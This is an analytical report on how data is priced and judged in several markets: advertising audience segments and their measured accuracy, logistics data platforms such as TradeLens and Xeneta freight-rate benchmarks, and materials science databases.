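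Data may be harder to review than ordinary goods, and the evidence on this comes from simulations. *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (Yamamoto and Hayashi, 2025) simulated 2,000 sellers and 2,000 buyers of factory data over 120 months. Both groups learned from experience which strategies worked best. Sellers could focus on trust, price or quality, or choose a standard mixture of the three. The paper estimated how much buyers care about quality and reputation by studying 500 users of Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and treating their votes for datasets as purchases.

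They compared a market without reputations with five existing ways of scoring sellers. One gives recent reviews more weight, and another scores sellers with few reviews cautiously. PageRank, developed to rank web pages, gives higher scores to sellers that trade with well-connected buyers. PowerTrust gives more weight to trusted reviewers, and PeerTrust combines the reviewer's reliability with the quality and date of the purchase.

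The market without reputations had the highest average quality and the closest link between price and quality, but sellers and the platform earned the least. PageRank produced the highest earnings and the lowest quality, because a few well-known sellers made most of the sales whether or not their data was good. Yamamoto and Hayashi designed a hybrid based on PeerTrust that limits the influence of new sellers' early reviews and of very frequent reviewers. Of the reputation systems, this hybrid had the closest link between price and quality.

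The simulation does not establish that reputation systems make data worse. In the simulated market without reputations, buyers could see the quality of the data directly, so there was no hidden quality for reviews to reveal. PeerTrust and the hybrid also weighted reviews using the data's true accuracy, which a real marketplace often wouldn't know. "Trust-oriented" sellers had an average accuracy of only 0.50, compared with 0.80 for quality-oriented ones, so rewarding trust may have rewarded cheap, inaccurate data. The researchers did not test how far the results depended on these settings, and they acknowledge that this weakens their claims.

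A separate simulation reached a more favourable conclusion about reviews. In *Optimization of Data Provider Strategies Using Reinforcement Learning*, Yamamoto and Hayashi hypothesised that reviews would encourage sellers to offer better data at higher prices, and concluded that a review system helps good data circulate. The contrast suggests that the results depend heavily on how the simulated market works.

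Neither simulation shows whether the best-informed buyers would write honest reviews. A lab that discovers an excellent, underpriced archive has good reason to keep quiet, since praise would attract competitors and lead the owner to charge more.

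## Advertising data: does the price follow accuracy?

Advertisers rarely test data before they pay for it, and many can't judge it afterwards. Even so, American companies spent $19.2 billion on third-party data and related targeting services, according to a 2018 industry estimate quoted in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019).

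### From browsing record to audience segment

Data brokers track people online mainly with cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser on different websites. A broker may label a user female if they often visit makeup websites, or older if they visit retirement websites. Browsers with the same label form an audience segment, such as "men aged 25 to 34" or "interested in travel". Brokers keep their sources and methods secret.

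An advertiser chooses a segment on a buying platform, which is software that buys advertising space across many websites. When a browser in the segment opens a page with space for sale, the platform can show the ad there. The broker usually earns a fixed fee for every thousand ads shown. Published fees ranged from $0.43 to $2.38 and averaged $1.33. At the average fee, the data for 100,000 ads costs $133, whether the labels are right or wrong. The advertiser is therefore paying by quantity, measured in uses of a label rather than records. This fits Azcoitia and colleagues' finding that list prices of marketing data are closely linked to volume.

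### Why an advertiser may never find out

The advertiser sees clicks and sales, which are poor evidence of whether the labels are accurate. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 men in the intended group buy after seeing an ad, compared with 1 in 10,000 other people. The advertiser can expect about 16 sales from 100,000 ads if 59% of them reach the intended men, and 14 if only 40% do. Chance alone typically moves the total by about four, so the advertiser can't tell the difference from one campaign.

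Specialist measurement doesn't always help. Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) points out that the reports advertisers receive after a campaign can depend on the same faulty records as the targeting. Few companies have verified records of their own to check the data against. Tucker therefore concludes, in INFORMS's *Researchers Lift the Curtain Behind the “Black Box” of Data Broker Records* (2019), that advertisers have "little chance" of assessing what they buy, which makes audience data a credence good for most of them.

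### Three field tests

Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield had better evidence than an ordinary advertiser has. In early 2016 they asked each of six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's ad 100,000 times to men in Australia aged 25 to 54. Each platform chose its own data and websites. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, then used its panel and Facebook data to check who had seen the ads. On average, 59% of the ads reached the intended group, ranging from 40% for the worst platform to 72% for the best.

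In late 2016 the researchers tested brokers' labels without the platforms, by comparing them with the age and sex that members of an online survey panel had reported for themselves. In a third test, they did the same for interests.

| Audience | Correct | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–54, through buying platforms | 59% | 26.5% | +123% |
| Men aged 25–54, brokers' labels only | 24.4% | 26.5% | −8% |
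| Men | 42.3% | 50% | −15% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | +7% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | +43% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | +77% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% | +30% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | +30% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | +71% |

Shared devices explain some of the errors. Labels of "male" were right 51% of the time in households without children and 37% in households with them. Neumann and colleagues can only speculate about why the platforms did so much better than the brokers. A platform can also reach more men by choosing websites that men read, so the 59% isn't necessarily due to the data.

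The comparisons with chance are less reliable than the hit rates. The chance rates came from the general population, but if only 40% of the panel's members were men, a 42.3% hit rate would be slightly better than chance. For most brokers, the test of men aged 25 to 54 could cover only those aged 25 to 44, who make up about 18% of internet users by the study's figures, so a 24.4% hit rate is better than chance. The interest comparisons may instead make the data look more accurate than it is, because anyone who wanted to travel even once counted as interested in travel, while the chance rate was the share of Australians with a passport.

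The differences between brokers are harder to dismiss. Their accuracy in identifying men ranged from 25.7% to 62.7%. At a fee of $1.33 per thousand, a thousand correctly labelled men would cost $5.18 in data fees from the worst broker and $2.12 from the best.

### What the labels were worth

Neumann and colleagues then asked whether targeting paid for itself. They combined published averages for each cost of a campaign, including the platform's and agency's percentage fees. The last row below is the total divided by the share of ads that reached the intended men (59% with targeting and 26.5% without).

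| Cost per thousand ads | Display, targeted | Display, untargeted | Video, targeted | Video, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising space | $1.36 | $1.36 | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Data | $1.33 | – | $1.33 | – |
| Other fees | $1.51 | $0.31 | $6.57 | $0.98 |
| Total | $4.20 | $1.67 | $18.90 | $11.98 |
| Total per thousand intended men | $7.12 | $6.30 | $32.03 | $45.21 |

For display ads, the still or animated banners on web pages, targeting raised the cost by 151% but accuracy by only 123%. An advertiser would have reached more of the intended men for the same money by showing the ad to everybody. Video space costs much more, so showing a video ad to the wrong people wastes more money. Targeting raised the cost of video ads by only 58% for the same gain in accuracy, so an advertiser would have reached far more of the intended men for the same money by targeting.

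The same figures give the highest data fee at which targeting breaks even, if the data deserves all the credit for the accuracy:

| Share of ads reaching the intended men | Highest fee, display | Highest fee, video |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.12 | $0.74 |
| 59% | $0.98 | $6.93 |
| 72% | $1.57 | $11.17 |

The value of the data therefore depends heavily on its accuracy and the price of the ad space, but a fixed fee of $1.33 doesn't vary with either.

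### A rarer audience

Sex and common interests are easy to guess, so targeting might be more useful for people who are hard to find. Researchers working with a large IT company tested this in the United States in 2019 and 2020 by looking for people with some responsibility for buying IT at work. Two brokers supplied lists of named people, and three supplied segments inferred from online behaviour. The researchers surveyed 1,249 people from these segments and 600 random visitors to the same network of websites and apps. They later tried two alternatives based on what visitors had said about themselves.

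| Targeting | Typical data fee per thousand ads | Share with IT buying responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16% |
| Inferred segments | $1.50–3.00 | 9–11% |
| Lists of named people | $2.00–3.00 | 16–18% |
| Men aged 45–64 | $2.00–3.00 | 23% |
| Readers of technology or business content | $0.29–1.33 | 28–42% |

The brokers' segments did no better than picking visitors at random, and the cheapest method was the most accurate. This comes closest to a comparison of price and accuracy, but the fees are typical market ranges, not what the five brokers charged. The reader groups also came from people's own survey answers, which may be more reliable than the segments usually sold at those prices. Busy executives may also be less likely than other visitors to fill in a survey to unlock an article or a game.

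The study also found faults at two earlier stages. When the researchers looked up 1,354 people from the lists, only about one job title in six matched. To use such lists online, an advertiser needs a matching service to connect names with browsers. One service reported matches for 75% of 100,000 real profiles. The researchers then altered the email addresses and removed other identifying details, so that hardly any profile should have matched a single person. The service still reported matches for 74%.

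### When an accurate label still loses money

Even a correct label can be a bad purchase if the segment is too small. Ahmadi, Abou Nabout and colleagues (2023), in *Overwhelming Targeting Options*, calculated how much better a targeted campaign has to perform to be as profitable as an untargeted one. If a thousand untargeted ads cost $11 and bring in $40, the profit is $29. A segment that contains half the audience costs $12 per thousand ads. The advertiser can show only half as many ads, so each thousand has to make $58 in profit. To do that, it has to bring in $70, which is 75% more than the untargeted ads.

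They applied this calculation to 71 segments on the music service Spotify and 640 simulated advertisers. In more than half the cases, clicks per ad, purchases per click and profit per purchase would all have to double. Earlier research suggests that targeting rarely doubles even the click rate.

This result assumes that the advertiser could afford to reach everybody. If its budget is fixed and too small to reach all of either audience, the advertiser in the example needs only a 9% improvement to cover the rise from $11 to $12. Many small businesses are presumably in that position.

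A small field test on Facebook was also discouraging. An Austrian agency spent €1,900 on each of three campaigns for a car dealer. The broadly targeted campaign had a click rate 2% higher than the untargeted one, but needed a rate 21% higher to match the untargeted campaign's profit. The narrowly targeted campaign's click rate was 29% higher, but it needed to be 33% higher. Neither difference in click rates was statistically significant. Ahmadi and colleagues also found that Apple's privacy changes, which made Facebook's data less accurate, hurt narrow campaigns more than broad ones.

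### What recent audits found

Internet TV advertising relies heavily on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Brokers link them to postal and email addresses. Truthset, a company that sells accuracy ratings, compared links from six data providers with records from two internet providers and a TV service. It then trained a model on these records to estimate the accuracy of the remaining links. In Truthset's preliminary results, links to postal addresses were right 13% of the time on average, ranging from 4% to 18% by provider, and links to email addresses were right 16% of the time.

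Truthset multiplies the 13% accuracy of the postal links by the accuracy of two later stages, 51% and 43%, and concludes that only about three cents of every advertising dollar reach the intended audience. That is probably too pessimistic, because an ad sent to the wrong home can still reach someone in that audience. If a fifth of all homes belong to the target group, even random delivery would spend about 20 cents of each dollar on them.

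Demographic labels are also still often wrong. Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing* reported in February 2026 that Truthset had found an average error rate of 55% across 25 demographic categories. According to PPC Land's *Yahoo DSP gains Truthset audiences rated against 30 60 data waste*, accuracy varied widely by category, at 61% for gender segments and 13% for age segments. These figures are also hard to interpret without chance rates, since 13% could be good for a very narrow age band and terrible for a wide one.

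A broker's average accuracy may also mislead a particular advertiser. Sapiezynski (2024) describes five field tests with 15 brokers in which better-off people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. A luxury brand could therefore get better data than a discount shop at the same price per thousand.

### Labels for the labels

The advertising industry tried to help buyers by describing segments more fully. In 2019 its standards body, IAB Tech Lab, introduced a data label modelled on food nutrition labels. The label includes the data's sources, how it was collected, how often the broker updates it and how far back it goes (IAB Tech Lab, 2020). According to AdExchanger's *IAB Tech Lab releases data transparency standard with audits to give it teeth*, the label came with annual audits because earlier transparency efforts had achieved little.

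Participation was voluntary, and few companies used the labels. The first buying platform to adopt them was Yahoo's, in 2025, after what AdExchanger called "years of inaction" (*Yahoo Is The First DSP To (Finally) Adopt The IAB Tech Lab’s*). A Yahoo executive said that without the labels, buyers usually see only a general description and a price.

The labels record provenance, which doesn't establish accuracy. A broker could truthfully state that it inferred sex from the past 30 days of browsing and still be wrong about most of the people in the segment. Truthset rates accuracy directly, with grades from AAA to B. By August 2026 its ratings had reached four advertising platforms, according to PPC Land's *FreeWheel gains Truthset accuracy grades for CTV audience matching* (2026). In AdExchanger's *Magnite Adds A Data-Quality Layer To Its CTV Inventory*, Truthset's chief executive says that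 sellers can now start charging more for smaller, more accurate segments, which suggests that they generally didn't before.

### New ways to charge

Some brokers have replaced the fixed fee with a percentage of the cost of the ad space, though not to reward accuracy. They did so because a fixed fee takes a large share of an advertiser's budget when the space is cheap. AdExchanger's *Why Some Data Companies Are Selling Data As A Percent Of Media* gives the example of a $2 data fee, which would take 40% of the budget if the space cost $3. Google accepts only percentage pricing for its "commerce audiences", according to its *About commerce audiences in Display & Video 360*. In one way, a percentage reflects the data's value better than a fixed fee does, because good targeting saves more money when the space is expensive. But the percentage is the same whether a broker is right 60% of the time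 or 30%.

The Trade Desk, which runs a large ad-buying platform, announced a bundle in 2025 that gives advertisers access to many brokers' segments for 3.3% or 4.4% of the cost of their ads. Its software scores each segment by how closely it resembles the advertiser's own customers. *How Audience Unlimited scales data use for all stakeholders* says that brokers who balance relevance and price can get better payouts. This arrangement is closer to paying for usefulness, and a segment could score well even if its label were wrong. *Audience Unlimited* reports that campaigns using third-party data were "46% more efficient", which probably means they paid about 46% less for each new customer or similar result. Advertisers who buy data may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the data may not have caused the whole difference.

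### Did accurate brokers earn more?

Inaccurate data clearly kept selling at a price per unit. It is unknown whether accurate data sold for more, because none of these studies matches individual brokers' prices with their accuracy. Neumann and colleagues used average fees, and Truthset published no prices. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the fee rises as a segment gets narrower, but don't test whether it rises with accuracy. The broker whose "male" labels were right 62.7% of the time may have charged 2.4 times as much as the broker whose labels were right 25.7% of the time, in which case each correct label cost about the same from either broker.

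The evidence for adverse selection is weaker still. Akerlof predicted that good sellers would leave the market, but nobody tracked which brokers left. His argument also requires sellers to know how good their data is, and some brokers may not. The six in Truthset's audit joined partly to learn how accurate their data was.

AdExchanger's *IP Address Match Rates Are a Joke* describes better signs of moral hazard. It reports that data providers pad their files with old records and too many IP addresses per home to offer more matches. In an audit, Truthset counted an average of 3.2 addresses per home in the data providers' files, compared with 1.2 in internet providers' records. Advertising agencies encourage this padding by asking for as many matches as possible. Jon Watts, who runs an industry group that commissioned the audit, said that the staff who buy ads are "compensated not to ask questions".

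Buyers could test audience data more than they do. A shop that knows the ages of 400 customers in a segment could compare them with the broker's age labels and estimate the labels' accuracy for those customers to within about five percentage points. Its customers may not be typical of the whole segment, but the check would expose a broker that was usually wrong. So audience data is a credence good partly because buyers have had little reason to test it.

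### Where training data is different

A model developer can judge purchased data much more reliably than an advertiser can. With 10,000 test questions, it can measure a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point, while the advertiser in the earlier example had to judge its data from about 15 sales. The developer can also retrain the model without the purchased data. An advertiser can run a randomised trial, but it has to pay for every ad and may need millions of them to detect a small difference.

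Wrong labels also do different damage in advertising than in AI training. An advertiser can waste an ad on each mislabeled person, and correct labels on other people don't recover that money. A model can still learn from many imperfect examples if their errors are independent. For example, if 25 people label the same image and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 85% of the time.

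A large AI lab is therefore much less likely than an advertiser to keep buying bad data without noticing. A small company that buys labelled data but can't afford repeated training runs is closer to the advertiser's position.

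## Logistics data: will rivals trade through one platform?

Unlike advertising brokers, who sell data about strangers, logistics companies mostly hold data about their own customers, and the firms that would pay most for it are often their competitors. Suppose a shipping line charges a furniture maker $2,000 to move a container from Shanghai to Rotterdam. A rival that saw the price, the customer's name and the contract's end date could offer $1,950 just before renewal.

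Some kinds of logistics data give away more than others:

| Data | What it helps predict | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Freight rates | Transport budgets | Discounts |
| Shipment events, such as a container leaving a port | Arrival times | Customers and volumes |
| Ship positions | Port congestion | Little, because ships broadcast them |
| Port and warehouse records | Staffing needs, stock shortages | How well a product is selling |

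Good predictions often need data from several competitors. In Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues (2022), *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption*, an IBM vice president says that the shipping industry loses tens of billions of dollars by moving empty containers to where exporters need them. Knowing where all the world's containers are would help, but each shipping line knows only where its own are.

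The number of records is a poor guide to what each company's data adds. In *Towards a Human-Centric Data Economy*, Andrés Azcoitia (2023) used data on taxi rides in Chicago, Porto and New York to predict transport demand and travel times. A dataset's entropy (a measure of variety) and its similarity to the average were more closely related to its Shapley value (a measure of its contribution to the predictions) than its volume was.

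### TradeLens

More than 40 organisations may exchange documents about a single shipment. Forty organisations would need 780 connections to link directly with one another, but only 40 to link through a shared platform.

Maersk, then the world's largest container line, and IBM launched TradeLens in August 2018 as a shared platform for the industry. Shipping lines, ports, customs offices and cargo owners could use it to share documents and follow containers. It ran on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no participant can change alone. Maersk's own traffic gave TradeLens data on nearly 20% of the world's container trade, but the head of TradeLens said that without a network that included the other lines, "we don't have a product".

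A Maersk manager recalled those lines asking, "Why should I join something that IBM has built for Mærsk?" Maersk responded by running TradeLens through a separate subsidiary, GTD Solution, with its own staff and computer systems. GTD offered all the lines equivalent terms and set up an advisory board of customers. Each participating line had its own channel on the blockchain, so rivals outside a transaction received none of that line's customer information. For sensitive documents, the shared ledger held only a code computed from the file.

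Several rivals joined TradeLens. Zim signed up in April 2019, according to FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*, and four larger lines (MSC, CMA CGM, Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express) had joined by the end of July. The platform eventually tracked almost 4 billion events and over 70 million containers, according to ISG Research's *Foundational Blockchain Founders as TradeLens Shuts Down*.

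Maersk and IBM announced in late November 2022 that they would close TradeLens. Maersk said they had built a viable platform but had not achieved "full global industry collaboration", and that TradeLens therefore fell short of the financial results it needed as an independent business.

### Was Maersk's ownership to blame?

That explanation is convenient for the owners because it puts the blame on other companies, but outside research supports the claim that distrust was a problem. For *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects*, Najati interviewed 12 people in 2023 and 2024. One said companies were reluctant to share data with a for-profit business and doubted that TradeLens would give them enough in return.

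Najati's interviewees also described a complicated platform that was difficult to connect to companies' existing systems. TradeLens charged subscriptions and data access fees, which may have deterred smaller firms, and it failed to persuade enough users to pay. The interviews can't show which cause mattered most. Five of the 12 interviewees worked at consulting firms or universities, and the complaints about governance conflict. One interviewee thought the structures were too rigid, while another wanted a stronger central authority.

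TradeLens had signed up five of the six largest ocean carriers by the time of the study by Jovanovic and colleagues, yet it still closed. This suggests that rivals' distrust of Maersk's ownership was only part of the problem. But membership doesn't prove trust, since a carrier could join and then share as little data as possible.

The technical safeguards also addressed only one of the rivals' concerns. Separate channels could stop Maersk from reading a competitor's data, but Maersk could still profit if the platform succeeded, or gain influence over a system its competitors had come to depend on.

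Joint ownership has its own difficulties. Seven large carriers founded INTTRA, an online booking portal, in 2000. A shipping analyst told Jovanovic and colleagues that if many carriers had a veto, some would settle for a basic product and block improvements. A consortium of maritime companies runs a newer platform, the Global Shipping Business Network. Najati thinks its shared control and lack of a direct profit motive should encourage companies to join, but considers it too recent to judge.

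### Paying for an average with data

A freight-rate benchmark requires much less of its members. Each contributes the rates it pays and sees statistics for the whole market, but not other members' contracts. Xeneta, a Norwegian company, sells such benchmarks for sea and air freight. It reports that more than 500 organisations use its data and that 89% of customers renewed in 2025.

Members pay fees and supply data. Xeneta's *Terms of Service* (2024) require customers to share their rates regularly unless their contract makes an exception. If customers fail to do so, Xeneta can cut off their access after 14 days' notice. The customer still owns its rates, but Xeneta owns the combined data. Individual order forms set the fees, so there is no posted price. SONAR's *SCORE*, an American consortium for companies that ship goods, also offers benchmarks in return for data.

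Some freight data has a public price. SeaRates' *Container Freight Index Pricing* offers 20 requests a month for free, with updates up to 48 hours late, and 100 requests for $115 a month. A customer that used all 100 would pay $1.15 for each.

A benchmark can be useful long before the whole industry joins. Xeneta releases figures only when it has at least five rates for a given route, day and type of container, according to its *Methodology, Data and Security*. TradeLens, by contrast, needed the shipping line, the ports and the customs offices along a container's journey, so one missing participant left a gap. Xeneta's survival therefore doesn't prove that TradeLens would have lasted under a neutral owner.

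The benefit to a member is also easier to measure. The tool company Stanley Black & Decker spends over $100 million a year on logistics and reports saving 3–5% by using Xeneta, or at least $3 million to $5 million if the savings apply to the whole amount. Xeneta chose this example for its advertising, and Stanley Black & Decker might have negotiated some of the savings without a benchmark.

The fifth rate on a route is worth far more than the three-hundredth, because the fifth makes it possible to publish a benchmark. Xeneta could reward a member that has unusual routes with a lower fee, but outsiders can't tell whether it does because its order forms are private.

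### What the average gives away

When only a few members contribute, an average hides their individual rates less well than it seems to. Suppose five members report rates of $1,900, $1,950, $2,000, $2,050 and $2,100. The average is $2,000, but Xeneta also publishes a "Market Low", the rate below which 2.5% of the market falls. One common method would put this at $1,905, only $5 above the lowest contract. Members would not see whose contract it was, but they might guess on a route with one dominant customer.

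Averages also help platforms comply with competition law, which restricts exchanges of information that let competitors predict each other's conduct. Xeneta argues that its information is legal because it is aggregated, anonymous and backward-looking. It also sells forecasts, but a forecast for a whole route reveals much less than one company's pricing plans would.

### Why a member might send a false rate

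Some contracts base their price on a benchmark, which gives members a reason to distort it. The Loadstar's *Container shipping reliability slips as port congestion takes its toll* describes a contract between Ekornes, a Norwegian furniture maker, and the logistics company DB Schenker that bases its monthly rate on Xeneta data. Under such a contract, a customer would gain from a lower average and a logistics company from a higher one.

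Suppose the member that pays $2,000 in the five-rate example also has a contract to ship 1,000 containers at the benchmark average. If it reports a lower rate, the average falls by the size of the lie divided by the number of rates:

| Rates in the benchmark | False rate reported | Fall in the average | Saving on 1,000 containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,500 | $100 | $100,000 |
| 5 | $1,900 | $20 | $20,000 |
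| 200 | $1,500 | $2.50 | $2,500 |
| 200 | $1,900 | $0.50 | $500 |

Having more contributors is the best protection. Xeneta says its busiest routes have several hundred valid rates a day. An outlier filter would probably catch the $1,500 rate, but not the $1,900 one, which matches a genuine contract.

Members can also distort the average by failing to update their rates. If the market falls from $2,000 to $1,500 a container and two of the five members keep sending expired rates, the average is $1,700. A member that used this figure in negotiations might overpay by $200 a container. Updating rates takes work, and a member that doesn't do it can still see the other members' rates. But if a two-year contract is still in force, its old rate belongs in an average of what companies currently pay.

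Xeneta asks customers to make "reasonable efforts" to send accurate data. It says it also runs at least five layers of quality checks, combining machine learning with analyst review, and validates more than 15 million new ocean rates a month. But it still provides the data "as is" under its terms, with no warranty of accuracy.

DAT, an American company that publishes road freight rates, has stronger evidence because thousands of transport companies automatically send it their invoices. To report a false price, a company would need to produce a false invoice, which is riskier than typing a wrong number into a spreadsheet. DAT also requires a minimum number of submissions and shows how many companies and shipments each rate is based on. Xeneta's published minimum is a number of rates, several of which could come from one company.

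The operator of a benchmark without an automatic feed could request invoices for a random sample of rates. If it checked 10% each month, it would have about a 72% chance of catching a member that sent the same false rate for a year. But invoices may omit a rebate that the carrier pays later, and a member that chooses which invoices to send can leave out its most expensive contracts.

A statistical model can help check rates on routes where few companies ship. In an undated article, DAT describes a consortium of more than 130 shippers that pooled records of over 30 million shipments. The consortium used regression to estimate a rate for any route from the distance, origin, destination and type of service. An operator could compare a suspicious rate with this estimate, even on a route with only two or three contributors.

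### Who can own a benchmark

Xeneta promises that no carrier or freight forwarder can own a stake in it, and it takes rates only from shippers and forwarders, not carriers. Its investors include funds advised by the private equity firm Apax Digital, which led an $80 million investment at a $265 million valuation, according to PE Insights' *Xeneta announced an $80m investment at a $265m valuation*. Investors don't compete with Xeneta's customers for cargo, but they may eventually want to sell, and the next owner might not keep the promise.

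DAT belongs to Roper Technologies, according to Gartner's *DAT One*. DAT warns in its article that a company that manages a customer's transport shouldn't also supply the benchmark for judging that work, and says that it doesn't broker loads itself. But DAT runs a marketplace for truckloads, so it isn't entirely detached from the trade it measures.

A trade association or government can also run an exchange. Trucking companies that carry small loads share operational figures through their association after signing confidentiality agreements, according to Transport Topics' *NMFTA Launches Benchmarking Program for LTL Industry*. The American government runs a freight-data programme called FLOW, whose membership has grown steadily since 2022, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Why Join FLOW*. Neither the association nor the government competes with members for cargo, although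 some companies might hesitate to give data to a government that regulates them.

Koutroumpis and colleagues argue that existing data markets can be either large, with little control over the data, or small, with somewhat more control. Benchmarks partly avoid this trade-off by keeping the contracts private and selling only statistics calculated from them.

### Ship positions

Rivals have much less to hide when the data is already public. International rules require most large ships to broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio, through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Anyone nearby with a receiver can record the signals, and satellites pick them up far from land. Companies such as MarineTraffic, which the data company Kpler bought in 2023, combine these recordings and sell access by subscription.

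Some ship-tracking services also give contributors access in exchange for data. MarineTraffic gives free access to people who host receivers, and AISHub gives members a combined feed in exchange for the signals from their own receivers. A new receiver on a remote coast adds more coverage than another one in Rotterdam, even if it picks up fewer messages, so message count would be a bad basis for rewarding contributors.

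A ship's crew enters some of its tracking data by hand, and can switch off the transmitter or send a false position. Calculating the ship's speed between reports exposes some errors. If a container ship reports two positions 200 nautical miles apart within an hour, it would have had to travel at 200 knots, many times its top speed. A false position that drifts gradually from the true one is harder to spot, and detecting it may require a satellite image or a port's arrival record.

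Buyers may prefer to get ship positions and freight prices from one supplier. Xeneta lists AIS ship-tracking data among its sources, and in August 2025 it bought eeSea, which tracks ships' schedules and reliability, according to The Maritime Executive's *Data Sector Consolidation for Shippers as Xeneta Buys eeSea* (2025). Such mergers save customers from combining datasets themselves, but could leave them with fewer suppliers.

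### Use in AI models

Xeneta also uses its customers' rates to make forecasts. Its *Ocean freight rates* describes three- and six-month forecasts for seven major corridors, based on contract rates, machine learning and expert checks. A customer therefore helps create a forecast that its competitors can buy, and gets a better view of the market in return.

Xeneta's *Free Access Terms* (2026) let the company use AI internally but forbid it to train third-party large language models on customers' data. A model trained on individual contracts might reproduce some of them, and customers would then lose the protection that averaging provides. Paying customers can use the benchmarks in their own business, including in models and algorithms, but need written permission for other uses. An AI developer would therefore have to negotiate a separate licence to train a freight-pricing model for sale.

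The European Commission supports another approach, in which companies exchange data while keeping control of it. TradeLens offered much of this control, since documents stayed with their owners and other companies could open them only with permission. Even so, too few companies thought the service was worth paying for.

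## Materials science data: does checkable quality earn a premium?

Much materials science data consists of measured properties, such as the strength of an alloy. Another laboratory can in principle make a similar specimen and repeat the measurement, whereas an outsider can't reproduce a freight rate, which belongs to one contract on one day. If buyers pay extra for quality in any market, they should do so in this one, because they can check it.

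However, a number alone is not enough for such a check. Two pieces of steel with the same composition can differ in hardness if they were heated and cooled differently. A useful record therefore needs metadata, meaning the composition, processing history and measurement method.

### One alloy, six laboratories

Suppose six laboratories report the yield strength of the same aluminium alloy in megapascals (MPa). Yield strength is the stress at which a material starts to deform permanently.

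| Laboratory | Heat treatment | Test temperature | Yield strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hardened | 20 °C | 272 MPa |
| B | Hardened | 20 °C | 280 MPa |
| C | Hardened | 200 °C | 102 MPa |
| D | Hardened | 200 °C | 110 MPa |
| E | Softened | 20 °C | 52 MPa |
| F | Softened | 20 °C | 60 MPa |

Laboratories that worked under the same conditions differ by only 8 MPa. If the seller's file is missing the two middle columns, the buyer sees six values with an average of 146 MPa and a standard deviation of 94 MPa, which looks like very careless work. More records of this kind would make the average more precise but would not help, because the alloy does not have a strength of 146 MPa under any of these conditions.

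Suppose the buyer is designing a part that runs at 200 °C. It wants two independent measurements of the hardened alloy, and a new measurement costs $500. With the full table, it can use C and D and save $1,000. With the strengths alone, it has to pay for one measurement and can then guess that C and D match it, so the file saves at most $500 even though all six numbers are correct.

Missing details of this kind are a serious problem. *マテリアルDXプラットフォームの取り組み*, an article on Japan's national materials-data programme, names the shortage of large datasets with consistent processing and measurement conditions as one of the field's two main difficulties. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Data Curation* (2021), James Goddin of the materials-data company Granta recommended recording as much metadata as possible, because it isn't always clear beforehand which details will matter.

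Nobody should pay more for an existing record than a new measurement would cost, which also limits prices. Buyers can afford to check a large dataset only by sampling it. If 5% of the records are wrong, 59 random checks would probably find at least one error, and at $500 each they would cost $29,500. That is reasonable before a million-dollar purchase, but it is several times the price of a year's access to the main commercial collections.

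### Calculated data, which is free

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory launched the Materials Project in 2011. They use supercomputers to calculate the properties of crystals from quantum mechanics and give the results away. The collection covers more than 200,000 materials and 577,000 molecules and has over 650,000 registered users, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). The US Department of Energy supports the project. Amazon covers the cost of storing the data and lists it in its AWS data marketplace without requiring a subscription.

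A buyer with a particular question will find less data than the number of materials suggests. Horton, Huck and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project*, count 341,314 entries on whether a compound is stable, but only 12,128 on how it stretches and 327 on the boundaries between its grains. The calculations also require perfectly ordered crystals. Many real materials are disordered, so the project substitutes ordered approximations, which may not match what a laboratory makes at high temperature.

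These calculations are probably the easiest materials data to check. The project publishes its methods and keeps the metadata of each calculation, so anyone with suitable software and enough computing time can repeat one without making a specimen. The data is still free, so being checkable doesn't by itself let a seller charge for data.

Freely available calculations limit the price of measured data only where they can replace it. Measurements are much scarcer than calculations, and Berkeley Lab estimates that the open scientific literature has experimental data for fewer than 1% of compounds.

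### Measured data, sold by licence

The Pauling File, begun in 1993, is a collection of measurements that specialists have copied by hand from publications going back to 1891. The Materials Platform for Data Science (MPDS) sells online access to it and says the team has processed about half a million articles. Unidata, a data vendor, offers the same collection for machine learning as the *Materials Platform for Data Science (MPDS) Dataset*, with 1,075,676 sets of properties and 409,771 crystal structures. Unidata gives free samples but publishes no price.

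The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) records how atoms are arranged in inorganic crystals. It holds more than 260,000 structures and grows by about 12,000 a year, according to an undated description by Japan's science ministry, MEXT. The Powder Diffraction File, from the International Centre for Diffraction Data (ICDD), helps laboratories identify a substance from the way it scatters X-rays. FIZ Karlsruhe's *Support* page gives the 2026 prices for ICSD, and ICDD's *2027 Purchase Options* gives those for the Powder Diffraction File. These are the prices before tax:

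| Licence | Academic | Standard or industrial |
|---|---|---|
| ICSD, one user, one year | €670 | €3,320 |
| ICSD, five or more users, one year | €3,200 | €5,840 |
| Powder Diffraction File (PDF-5+), first year | $6,265 | $9,395 |
| Powder Diffraction File (PDF-5+), annual renewal | $1,375 | $2,115 |

The price of ICSD depends on who the customer is and how many people will use the data. An industrial user pays about five times as much as an academic one for access to the same structures. An industrial site with 20 users pays €292 per user, compared with €3,320 for a single user.

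Licence prices don't depend on the quality of individual records, even where the seller has graded it. ICDD's editors review every entry in the Powder Diffraction File and give it a quality mark, but a licence covers good and doubtful entries at one price. This makes sense for a reference work, because a laboratory identifying an unknown powder doesn't know in advance which entry it will need, and a mediocre entry for the right substance is more useful than an excellent one for the wrong substance.

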